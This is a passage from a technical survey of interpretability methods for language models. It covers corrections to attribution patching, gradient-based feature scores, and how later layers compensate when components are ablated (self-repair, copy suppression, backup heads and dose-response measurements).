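| IOI | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | Not run |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% | 32.98% |
| Greater-than | Pythia-410M | 35.68% | 25.55% | 21.47% | 24.62% |
| Greater-than | Gemma-2-2B | 7.41% | 0.62% | Not run | Not run |
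| Greater-than | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.51% | 7.75% | 6.51% | Not run |
| Factual recall | Pythia-410M | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% | 63.91% |
| Factual recall | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.57% | 35.79% | 32.06% | 31.95% |
| Factual recall | Gemma-2-2B | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Factual recall | Llama-3.1-8B | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% | Not run |
| Factual recall | Gemma-2-9B | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% | Not run |

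Five steps work very well for IOI in GPT-2 small, Qwen and Llama. IOI in Pythia-410M behaves like a⁵. One step overshoots badly, and five steps leave the error slightly below its original level. On factual recall, where first-order estimates are worst, five steps remove only 6% to 23% of the error.

These results are much weaker than the headline claim that one step reduces the top-five error on attention heads by 72% to 90%. Only greater-than in Gemma-2-2B shows a reduction that large. The median reduction across the 14 rows is about 26%, and in one row the error more than doubles. The headline range matches a different measure, the median error over all heads and prompts, which in Pythia-410M, for example, fell from 4.1% to 1.1%. The correction therefore works better on typical heads, whose estimates were already within a few per cent, than on the heads that matter most.

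The factual-recall errors may not come from curvature. Integrated Gradients, applied to one head at a time, gives the exact patching effect if it uses enough points. But on the three factual tasks where both Integrated Gradients and the five-step correction ran, both left errors of 32% to 64%, and their errors differed by at most half a percentage point. Because the two approximations agree so closely, both have probably converged, but to something other than the measured effect. If so, more steps would not help, and the more likely problem is a mismatch between the intervention in the reference measurement and the one the gradients describe.

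Zhang and Wang count ten backward passes per head for both the five-step correction and ten-point Integrated Gradients. The two methods were statistically tied on seven of nine tasks, and the five-step correction was better on the other two by 0.2 and 0.3 points. Zhang and Wang also report that the correction beat 35-point Integrated Gradients on IOI in Pythia-410M with 3.5 times less compute. But Integrated Gradients did better with ten points (17.26%) than with 35 (18.47%), so the 35-point version was a weak baseline.

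Two other methods did worse, partly because they have other aims. Integrated Hessians divides interactions among inputs, which gives δᵀHδ a weight of ¼ instead of the ½ that a Taylor correction needs. Its errors were 1.5 to 13.9 points higher than those of the five-step correction. GIM was less accurate than uncorrected attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks, as expected if GIM removes a form of compensation that activation patching includes.

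In circuit finding, better estimates mostly affect borderline cases. In GPT-2 small, previous-token head 4.11 has the seventh-largest true effect on IOI, but attribution patching underestimates it by a factor of 4.4 and ranks it 27th. One correction step moves it up to 12th. Across all 144 heads, the rank correlation with the true effects hardly changes, from 0.568 before the correction to 0.567 after it.

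For MLP neurons, taking the gradient after the nonlinear function instead of before it reduces the first-order error without extra computation. Overwriting the neuron at either point amounts to the same intervention, but a gradient taken after the function doesn't have to approximate the function itself. In Pythia-410M, the median first-order error was 35.2% before the function and 4.3% after it. Adding the second-order correction before the function reduced the error only to 11.7%.

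### Learning the error from a few exact measurements

Actually patching a component measures its true effect, which also gives the error of its first-order estimate. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses these errors to correct the estimates for unmeasured components. Many errors on the same prompt have the same sign, and the paper's method, Guided-AP, relies on this.

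On a single prompt, Guided-AP patches 256 neurons per layer. It chooses 64 of them to represent the whole range of first-order estimates, from small to large, and adds their median error to the estimate for every unmeasured neuron. The other 192 are the neurons with the largest estimates, and Guided-AP replaces those estimates with the exact effects. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates instead of the representative sample, the results got worse in eight of nine settings.

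They compared the methods on Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons in each MLP layer. The errors below are summed over all the neurons in a layer and divided by the sum of the true effects, ignoring signs, so they are not comparable with the top-five errors above.

| Method | IOI error | IOI seconds per layer | Factual error | Factual seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.474% | 0.29 | 1.828% | 0.28 |
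| One-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.321% | 18.69 | 1.758% | 18.70 |
| Four-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.314% | 131.52 | 1.757% | 131.57 |
| Exact patching of the largest estimates only | 1.292% | 2.61 | 1.725% | 1.29 |
| Guided-AP | 0.952% | 2.69 | 1.230% | 1.30 |
| Exact patching of every neuron | 0% | 125.24 | 0% | 53.43 |

Correcting the estimates for 256 neurons in four steps took longer than patching all 14,336 neurons exactly. An exact patch needs only a forward pass, while a second-order correction for one neuron needs at least one backward pass, which takes about twice as long. Computing a separate correction for each component therefore has no advantage over measuring its effect directly with a patch.

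Guided-AP reduces the error, but that error is already small. In larger evaluations of 100 prompts per task, it lowered the average error by 17% to 26% on Gemma-2-9B and by 14% to 18% on Qwen3-32B, compared with using the same time for exact patches alone. Both methods almost always identified the ten most important neurons correctly, so Guided-AP mainly improves estimates of the size of smaller effects.

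Errors can also recur across prompts. Zhang and colleagues measured heads' effects on 50 calibration prompts, averaged each head's error, and added that average to the head's mean estimate on new prompts. On factual recall in two Qwen models, this reduced the error of the mean effects by 75% to 79% without any patching on the new prompts. On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52%, because the heads had mostly been measured on prompts where the first-order estimates were large, and the errors there were not representative. Calibration also takes compute, so the method saves compute overall only after an estimated 500 to 2,700 prompts.

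### Why these corrections miss redundancy

Each of these corrections estimates the effect of changing one component while the others keep their original values. That effect can be zero for redundant components, such as the two inputs of the smooth OR function y = a + b − ab at a = b = 1. With b held at 1, the output stays at 1 as a goes from 1 to 0, so multi-step correction and Integrated Gradients give zero, just as the plain gradient does. Exact patching also gives zero, so Guided-AP has no error to learn from.

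The redundancy appears only in the cross term, which a Hessian-vector product can include if δ changes both components at once. Here H has zeros on its diagonal and −1 elsewhere, and δ = (−1, −1), so Hδ = (1, 1). Multiplying each entry by that component's change and halving gives −½ for each component. These add up to −1, the true effect of removing both. But −½ is the wrong estimate for removing a alone, which has no effect.

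The same problem arises when one product has to serve many components. Zhang and Wang attribute the low cost of their method to computing a single product for all components and reading off the part that belongs to each. For component i, that part is

½ δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + ½ Σ_{j≠i} δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ

Their correction is the first term alone, so the shared product gives the right answer only if the cross terms nearly cancel. Measurements by Zhang and colleagues on IOI in Qwen3-8B suggest how large these terms can be. They squared a head's cross terms with all the other heads, added the squares and took the square root. For the median head, the result was 77 times the head's own curvature. Cross terms of opposite sign can offset each other, so their net contribution may be much smaller, but we can't assume it is negligible.

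A researcher can therefore compute a separate product for each component, which takes more compute than an exact patch, or a shared product, which includes interactions between components. The shared product could indicate redundancy with little compute, although curvature at the starting point may not predict the effect of removing several components together.

### Gradient scores for learned features

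Researchers often choose learned features by how strongly their activity correlates with a behaviour, without using gradients, and then steer the model by adding a multiple of a chosen feature's direction to the residual stream. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that such correlations generally cannot determine even the sign of the intervention's effect. For example, if two activations are always equal in natural data and the output copies the second, the first predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone does not affect the output.

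Guo and colleagues found the same gap in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. When Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak", removing the feature that a statistical importance test ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403. The gradient closely predicted both results. They picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the gap but doesn't show how common it is.

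In the wider tests, the gradient correctly predicted the sign of a single-feature ablation's effect in 91% to 97% of the cases where the effect was nonzero, compared with 17% to 35% for a linear regression on the feature's activity. The gradient also predicted the size of the effect more accurately, with an average error that was lower than the regression's by 0.11 to 0.30 standard deviations of the answer's log-probability, depending on the model.

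For steering, the gradient's accuracy depended on how far the activation moved. When the step was a quarter of the feature score's standard deviation, the median ratio of measured to predicted effect was between 1.000 and 1.001 in all four models. This test is lenient because Guo and colleagues steered in both directions and used half the difference between the two outputs, which cancels the second-order term. When steps were scaled to the feature's maximum observed activation, the predicted sign was still right for nearly all features. At five times that distance, the measured effect differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted size in most cases. The second-order term cancels there too, so these errors must come from third-order and higher terms.

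## How later layers compensate for an ablated component

Even when measured exactly, the effect of an ablation can understate what a component does, because later components may compensate for its loss. In GPT-2 small, for example, backup heads compensate when the name mover heads are ablated. Researchers measure this self-repair by comparing the later components' outputs before and after the ablation.

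### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the change in the right token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect (DE):

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on unrelated text, which usually adds almost nothing to that token's logit, so the change in the head's direct effect (ΔDE) is about −0.5. If no later component responded, the logit would also fall by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

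The logit is a sum of direct effects when the normalisation scale is fixed, so a researcher can trace the 0.3 to particular components. The numbers below are invented.

| Component | Direct effect before | Direct effect after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablated head | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| Later head A | 0.10 | 0.30 | +0.20 |
| Later neuron B | −0.25 | −0.10 | +0.15 |
| Later head C | 0.40 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
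| Everything else | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.00 |
| Logit of the right token | 2.00 | 1.80 | −0.20 |

After the ablation, head A contributes more to the logit than before, and neuron B, which was lowering the logit, now lowers it less. Head C contributes less, perhaps because it used the ablated head's output. Self-repair is the net result of these changes, so it can be small even when some components respond strongly. If self-repair is negative for a head that was helping, Rushing and Nanda call it downstream breakage.

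Two toy models from McGrath and colleagues show why it matters whether a later component cancels an early component's output or replaces it after ablation. In both, the early component writes 2, and removing it leaves the output unchanged. In the first model, the later component writes −2 until the early one is removed, then writes nothing, so the output stays at 0. In the second, the later component writes 2 only after the early one is removed, so the output stays at 2. The early component has a direct effect of 2, a total effect of 0 and a self-repair of 2 in both models, but its contribution survives to the output only in the second. To tell the models apart, a researcher has to check the later component's direct effect in the unmodified run.

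### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family and tracked the logit of the model's top prediction. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They expected each ablation to lower the logit by at least the layer's direct effect, since it could also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers the logit fell by less than that, and outside the late layers the drop was only weakly correlated with the direct effect.

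In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the prediction, while the other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster whose severed heads grew back. Several later MLP layers lowered the top token's logit in the unmodified run, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure, and lowered it less after the ablation.

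Across all the prompts, "The Hydra Effect" compares the total change in later layers' direct effects with the ablated layer's direct effect. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. The linear fit was best for layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of the compensation for that layer came from later MLPs suppressing the logit less, whereas later attention layers played a larger part when earlier layers were ablated. The most predictable compensation was therefore mainly reduced suppression, which the name "Hydra" describes poorly.

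Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 small developed backup heads because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require it, although dropout could still strengthen the effect in other models. They speculate, without testing it, that training updates sometimes break components by accident, which would favor networks that tolerate such failures.

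### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda used a smaller intervention than removing a whole layer, and more varied text than factual prompts. They ablated individual attention heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of The Pile, its training dataset. For many heads, ablation lowered the correct token's logit by less, on average, than the head's direct effect. The same happened in GPT-2 and Llama models, mainly in later layers. The compensation was usually incomplete, so most of these ablations still lowered the logit somewhat.

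Repair varies widely around these averages. For a single head, it ranged from almost nothing on some tokens to more than the head's entire direct effect on others, so the ablation improved the prediction in those cases. One head in Pythia-410M had sizeable direct effects that were not clearly related to the change in the logit. Rushing and Nanda conclude that self-repair probably has no single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) disagree in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, arguing that the compensation is already present before the ablation.

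Some heads in the last layer also showed self-repair, even though no attention or MLP layer follows them. In Pythia, a layer's attention heads and MLP read the same input in parallel, so the last layer's heads feed only into the final normalisation and the unembedding. The unembedding is linear, so the repair can only come from the normalisation.

### Normalisation and opposing neurons

The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a scale S that is proportional to the stream's length. If an ablation changes the scale to S′ and no other component responds, the logit changes by

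Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

A head that writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream makes the stream longer. Removing the head reduces the normalisation scale, and dividing by a smaller scale enlarges everything that remains. With a logit of 10, S/S′ = 1.02 and ΔDE = −0.5, the logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31, so normalisation alone offsets 0.19 of the 0.5 loss. The smaller scale enlarges the difference between two logits in the same way.

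Rushing and Nanda measured the scale for one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. The ratio S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head, in the last layer, could raise the correct token's logit even where the head had been increasing it.

The paper estimates that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. This figure is rough because the paper limits each token's share to between 0% and 100% before averaging, so a share that fluctuated widely around zero would still have a clearly positive average. The paper treats the figure as evidence that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement. It also describes the 30% as a share of self-repair, but the calculation gives a share of the head's direct effect.

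Most of the MLP layers' erasure on a given token comes from a few neurons. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and, for each token, found the neuron that compensated most. That neuron typically had a negative direct effect, which became less negative after the ablation. In Llama-7B, whose last MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, the most responsive neuron compensated for at least 10% of a late head's direct effect on over 40% of the tokens they examined.

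The neurons that respond most vary from token to token, so they are not dedicated to repairing a particular head. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of tokens. About 40% of the neurons in the last layer also changed by small amounts that partly cancelled out. Because some neurons changed in the opposite direction, the most responsive ones can appear to explain more than 100% of the layer's repair.

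### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explain one opposing component in detail. It is head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit. On the prompt "All's fair in love and", it works as follows:

1. Earlier components predict that the next word is "love", which has already appeared.
2. Head 10.7 picks up this prediction from the residual stream and attends back to the earlier "love".
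3. It writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

The head's weights support this account. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token makes it one of the ten that the head suppresses most. For 95.7%, when the model predicts a token, the head attends to that token more than to any other. McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does except suppress tokens that the model was already predicting strongly. On ordinary web text, this preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the output probabilities, so the head is not specific to IOI.

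This mechanism leads directly to self-repair because head 10.7 has less to suppress when an ablation removes the components that predict a repeated word. McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers on the IOI task and added up the changes in the later heads' direct effects. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total.

Backup heads respond differently. They attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it, but when the name movers are ablated, the backups attend to it more and raise its logit. It is less clear what the backups detect. McDougall and colleagues edited the name movers' output but kept the part that directly predicts the answer. They found that some of the negative heads' response depended on that part, while most of the backups' response depended on something else.

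Rushing and Nanda offer a possible reason why backups exist. In their "iterative inference" hypothesis, the stream holds a draft of the answer, and each layer refines it. Several heads can perform the same task, and the first to do so also signals that the task is complete. If an ablation removes that head, the next capable one performs the task instead. In support, the backups began copying names when Rushing and Nanda gave them the stream that the name movers normally read. However, previous-token and induction heads did not seem to have such backups, so the hypothesis probably covers only some tasks.

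Later layers also oppose earlier ones in runs without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to partly reverse the previous layer's output. The average cosine similarity between the two outputs was about −0.2. Scaling up the earlier layer's output strengthened the opposition almost in proportion, and removing that output could turn the opposition into support. GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, so the pattern does not explain the backup heads or copy suppression in GPT-2 small.

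### Repair as models grow

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured self-repair to find out why compressing a language model can damage it less than expected. They studied the heads that retrieve the right name in IOI and split the result of damaging them into separate terms:

H = D − R − B − N

D is the direct contribution to the logit difference that the damaged heads lose, and H, the harm, is how much the logit difference actually falls. The repair consists of R, the release of copy suppression; B, the net change in all other heads and MLP layers; and N, the effect of the final normalisation.

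In GPT-2 XL, Gupta and colleagues zeroed the ten retrieval heads with the largest direct contributions. The rest of the network restored 0.97 logits. Other heads and MLPs contributed 0.51 and weaker copy suppression contributed 0.32, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. Before the ablation, the suppression heads lowered the logit difference by 0.41, so the ablation removed more than three quarters of this effect.

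They then compared six Pythia models, adjusting the ablations so that each removed about 0.8 logits of direct contribution. The values are averages over 2,000 new prompts.

| Model | Lost contribution (D) | Suppression release (R) | Other heads and MLPs (B) | Normalisation (N) | Harm (H) | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.161 | 0.120 | −0.067 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.021 | 0.045 | −0.226 | 128% |
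| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.752 | 0.028 | −0.027 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.180 | 0.065 | 0.476 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.153 | 0.009 | 0.561 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.144 | 0.049 | 0.581 | 32% |

The three smaller models repaired slightly more than they lost, and the three larger ones repaired less than half of what they lost. Most of the decline happened between 1.4B and 2.8B. Gupta and colleagues attribute part of it to copy suppression, which lowers the logit difference by about 1.1 in the intact 410M model but only 0.2 in the 12B model, so the larger model has less suppression to release. This explanation fits the smallest and largest models but not the 1B and 1.4B models, where release contributed almost nothing and other components did nearly all the repair.

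Larger models can have backups even when B is small. Gupta and colleagues repeated the ablation while holding the most responsive backup heads at their original outputs. In the 12B model, this increased the harm by 0.30 logits, although the net response of all the attention heads outside the ablated and suppression sets was only 0.07. Other heads' contributions may have fallen while those of the backups rose, but Gupta and colleagues have not tested this. The two figures need not match anyway, because the added harm includes effects on later components. Zeroing the retrieval heads at every position also removes information that other heads use, so part of the apparent decline in repair may be an increase in breakage.

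Gupta and colleagues found a similar trend when they quantised the retrieval heads' weights, storing them at 4-bit precision. The share of the lost contribution that reached the output rose from 55% in Pythia-410M to 91% in Pythia-12B, and in the OPT family from 41% in OPT-125M to 98% in OPT-6.7B. When they removed a random half of the eligible heads, repair showed no consistent trend with model size. All of these results come from IOI prompts, so they don't show whether larger models are generally worse at self-repair.

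### Distinguishing compensation from irrelevance

A small ablation effect can mean that a component is irrelevant or that later components compensated for its loss. Attribution patching has the same ambiguity because it estimates the same total effect. Compensation is the better explanation if the component had a substantial direct effect and later components' direct effects shifted to offset its removal.

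In the 1B model in the table, three other heads more than compensated for the ablated retrieval heads. The retrieval heads had directly contributed 0.795 to the logit difference, yet ablating them raised it by 0.226, which on its own would suggest that they slightly harm the task. When Gupta and colleagues held one backup head at its original output, the ablation still raised the logit difference, by 0.125. When they also held two copy-suppression heads fixed, the ablation lowered it by 0.815, about as much as the retrieval heads' direct contribution.

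The suppression heads did not seem to compensate in the original ablation, where their release was −0.045. Presumably the backup head restored the prediction of the right name, so they suppressed it as usual. With the backup head held fixed, that prediction weakened and they suppressed it less. One compensating component can therefore hide another, so a list of the components that changed after a single ablation may be incomplete.

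Comparing direct effects works only for components that write towards the answer. In the Chinchilla model, many early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. If an induction head were ablated and another head took over its role, the output and the later components' direct effects could stay the same, just as they would if the induction head were irrelevant. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to measure an internal state, such as the queries of the name movers, and check whether it recovers through a different route. In McGrath and colleagues' example, layer 20 restored part of the lost logit, but they leave open whether it also replaced the information that layer 18 supplied to other layers.

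Rushing and Nanda consider partial repair manageable for circuit finding. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out when repair hides part of their effect, though borderline components may not. To limit misleading repair, they suggest freezing the normalisation scale or avoiding zero ablation. These precautions do not help with a backup that is inactive in the intact model, because it has no direct effect or ablation effect to measure. Gong and colleagues therefore search for backups by ablating each candidate again after removing the primary heads.

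## How the response varies with the size of the intervention

Most ablation studies compare a network with a component intact to the same network with that component removed. This comparison doesn't show how later components respond when the component's signal is only partly removed. Suppose a later neuron lowers the right answer's logit by 2 in the intact model and has no effect on it after an upstream component is ablated. The neuron might keep lowering the logit by 2 until most of the upstream signal is gone, then stop abruptly. Or it might respond in proportion to the signal, lowering the logit by 1 when half of it is gone. Both patterns fit the two measurements, so researchers have to remove the signal in steps to tell which one occurs.

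A neuron that responds in proportion to the size of an intervention was already reacting to the upstream signal before the ablation, so its role in self-repair requires no separate mechanism for handling damage. Ahmad and colleagues argue that such proportional responses explain self-repair in general.

### A scale set by true and false statements

Ahmad and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion weights, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. In each prompt, they gave the model a statement and asked whether it was true or false. The true statements came from a collection of facts released by Meng and colleagues. Each had a false counterpart that differed only in the fact asserted, for example by naming a different city. For each model, Ahmad and colleagues kept only the pairs in which it classified both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs.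 They measured the margin, which is the average logit of the tokens for the correct answer minus the average logit of the tokens for the wrong answer.

Each pair supplies a natural unit for changing a neuron. Let a be its activation on the statement being run, a′ its activation on the partner, and m the midpoint between them. A dose of λ sets the activation to

m + λ(a − a′)/2

A dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 moves it to the midpoint between the two statements' activations, and −1 replaces it with the partner's. Doses below −1 push it past the partner's. If a neuron's activation is 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, a dose of 0 sets it to 3 on both, and a dose of −3 on the true statement sets it to 0.

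### Measuring a later neuron in the altered model

Ahmad and colleagues used only the weights to choose which parts of each model to study. They kept MLP neurons, attention-head channels and other weight directions whose output strongly promotes or suppresses words about truth, such as "true", "fake" or "wrong". From these, they selected one or two core neurons per model that supported the right verdict.

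Setting the core to dose −1 lowered the margin, summed over a true and a false statement, by 52.7% in Llama, 53.9% in Gemma, 54.9% in Qwen and 56.6% in Mistral. A dose of −1 removes the original signal and inserts the opposite one. Swapping everything the model computes about the statement would reverse the margin, a fall of 200%. The core accounts for only 26% to 28% of that fall, whereas Ahmad and colleagues conclude that it carries about half of the total effect.

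They then measured how each later direction responds to the core's dose, using a nested intervention:

1. Run the true and the false statement with the core at the chosen dose, and record the later direction's activation on each.
2. Run the true statement again with the core at the same dose, but overwrite the later direction's activation with the one recorded on the false statement.
3. Take the resulting fall in the margin as the later direction's contribution at that dose. Do the same for the false statement.

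A positive contribution supports the right verdict and a negative one opposes it. Ahmad and colleagues found that, for doses between −1 and +1, the contributions approximately follow a straight line:

response = own + gain × dose

The "own" term is the difference in the later direction at dose 0. The core then has the same activation on both statements, so this difference must come from other routes. At any other dose, the core's activation differs between the statements by the dose times its natural difference. If a fixed share of that difference carries through to the later direction, the core's contribution there is proportional to the dose, and the gain is the rate.

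### Counterweights and relays

A direction with a negative gain is called a counterweight. It opposes the core's signal, so weakening the core also weakens this opposition. A direction with a positive gain is called a relay, and it passes the core's signal on to the verdict. Of the 81 directions that come after a core neuron, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays.

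The strongest counterweight in Qwen has an own term of about −1.8 and a gain of about −1.2. It opposes the right verdict by 2.9 logits in the intact model, whose margin on true statements is 6.7, but by only 0.5 when the core is at dose −1. In Llama, where the margin is 3.6, the strongest counterweight's effect changes by only 0.06 logits over the same range. Eighteen of the 20 Llama directions have a reliable gain, but none is large enough to matter much for the verdict.

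A counterweight can support the right verdict overall. Several in Mistral have a negative gain and a larger positive own term, so they support the right verdict in the intact model and support it more as the core weakens.

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. They used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and swapped the two names to make each pair. Seven of the ten later heads they tested followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Copy-suppression head 10.7 was the strongest, with a gain of −0.886, seven times the size of the next. The others were name mover 10.0, four of Wang and colleagues' backup heads, and head 11.6, which is not on their list. This supports the view that at least some backup heads respond to the name movers before any ablation.

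Negative name mover 11.10 did not follow the law, because its response to the dose was curved. When Ahmad and colleagues added head 10.7 to the core and set its dose too, the curve became almost straight and the gain nearly quadrupled. Head 10.7 had apparently been masking much of 11.10's response.

### How well a straight line fits

Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines to doses +1, 0 and −1, with separate own terms for true and false statements, then tested them at doses +½ and −½. The lines explained 65% of the variance in the new measurements in Mistral, 80% in Gemma, 90% in Qwen and 91% in Llama. The median error was 9% of a direction's range of responses. By comparison, the response of a neuron that switched abruptly just after dose 0 would differ from its fitted line by 42% of its range at dose −½.

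The responses curve slightly. A quadratic curve through the same three doses predicted the new measurements with about a sixth of the straight line's squared error. Both new doses lie between the fitted ones, so the test shows only that responses change smoothly within the natural range.

Only ten of the 68 directions stayed on their fitted lines beyond dose −1. The table compares measured contributions on true statements with the fitted lines for the strongest counterweights in Qwen and Gemma.

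| Dose | Qwen, measured | Qwen, line | Gemma, measured | Gemma, line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −2.86 | −2.94 | −1.42 | −1.06 |
| −1 | −0.50 | −0.62 | +0.47 | +0.40 |
| −3 | +2.93 | +1.71 | +1.06 | +1.85 |
| −5 | +3.95 | +4.03 | +1.18 | +3.30 |
| −7 | +4.08 | +6.35 | +1.22 | +4.76 |

Ahmad and colleagues describe this as saturation, which fits the Gemma neuron. The Qwen neuron first rises faster than its line and levels off later, so its curve is S-shaped. These doses also push the core outside the range that real inputs produce, so the curves may be weak evidence of how the network normally operates.

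The effects of changing two core neurons are not additive. In Mistral, changing both at low doses moved the later directions by more than the sum of the separate effects. In Gemma, changing both at dose −1 produced an average change of 0.43 logits, slightly less than the 0.47 expected from adding the separate changes (0.34 and 0.13).

The size of a gain can be partly predicted from the weights. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the vector a core neuron writes matches the weights with which a later direction reads the stream. The rank correlation between this match and the size of the gain ranged from 0.55 in Llama to 0.82 in Gemma. The match doesn't predict the gain's sign, and it doesn't account for influence through attention weights. It also correlates about as well with a direction's contribution in the intact model, so it may reflect general importance to the task more than the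 gain itself.

All the evidence outside IOI comes from one task and one answer position. Only directions with legible vocabulary were candidates, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for other components. The law also doesn't rule out components that barely respond to the core in the intact model and become active only after an ablation.

### Where ordinary ablations fall on the scale

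Any replacement value corresponds to some dose. For a value v, the dose is

λ = 2(v − m)/(a − a′)

The table applies this to the neuron from the earlier example, whose activation is 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. The dataset mean of 3.5 is invented.

| Replacement | Value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's activation | 2 or 4 | −1 | −1 |
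| Midpoint | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −3 | +3 |
| Mean ablation | 3.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Resampling from a similar true statement | 4 | +1 | −1 |
| Resampling from a similar false statement | 2 | −1 | +1 |

Here, zero ablation removes information but also pushes the neuron far towards "false" on both statements, tripling its normal signal on the false one. Resampling from similar statements either changes nothing or inserts the full opposite signal, depending on the statement used. If the replacement comes from unrelated text, where a specialised neuron may be close to zero, the result resembles zero ablation.

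Mean ablation gives an average dose of 0 if the dataset contains equal numbers of true and false statements, but the dose on individual pairs can be far from 0. If the neuron's activations on a pair are 3.6 and 3.4, replacing them with a mean of 3 gives a dose of −5 on the first statement. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in either direction. On IOI, the dose from mean ablation fell outside the range from −1 to +1 for 8% of pairs with name mover 9.9 and 40% with name mover 9.6.

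They suggest that these uncontrolled doses explain why self-repair has looked so noisy. That is plausible for measurements on single prompts, such as the direct effects in most self-repair studies. Uncontrolled doses would not add this noise to their own nested measurement, because a fixed replacement makes the core identical on both statements and leaves only the own term. Rushing and Nanda also found that repair varied widely on ordinary text, where a token has no matched partner to define a dose.

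### Plateaus and jumps

Changing the whole residual stream can produce a very different curve. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) changed the stream after the first layer, at the last position only, from its value on one prompt to its value on another. They did this in 50 small steps and measured how far the final layer's output moved.

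When two prompts had different meanings, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" instead of "very", the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions. When the prompts were similar, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed almost in proportion. They conclude that similar prompts probably share a region.

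Janiak and colleagues then compared 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from books. The jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. Models with random weights gave nearly straight lines. Interventions after the seventh layer gave smoother curves than interventions after the first, though a jump remained. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

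The straight-line responses that Ahmad and colleagues found are compatible with these jumps. They changed one or two neurons in the middle or later layers, moving them between their values on statements that differed in a single fact. Janiak and colleagues replaced the whole residual stream near the start of the network, which leaves many more layers to amplify or suppress the change. On a plateau the gradient is close to zero, so a gradient-based estimate of the effect would be too, even for an intervention large enough to cross the boundary.

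### Sensitivity to particular directions

Plateaus may help a network tolerate interference between features. Many researchers think language models represent more features than the stream has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. The features' directions then overlap, so each active feature produces small false signals along the others' directions. A network could suppress these signals if it responded less to arbitrary directions than to feature directions.

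Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, looked for this pattern in six models. They rotated an early layer's activation towards a chosen direction without changing its length, and recorded the angle at which a late layer's response passed a threshold. Then they repeated this for mixtures of two directions. Let x and y be the sizes of the change along the two directions, each divided by the size that reaches the threshold on its own. The mixtures that just reached the threshold were close to a curve of the form

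xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

If p = 2, the curve is a circle, and an even mixture reaches the threshold at the same overall size as either direction alone. If p is larger, the mixture has to be larger to reach the threshold, so the network is especially sensitive to the two original directions.

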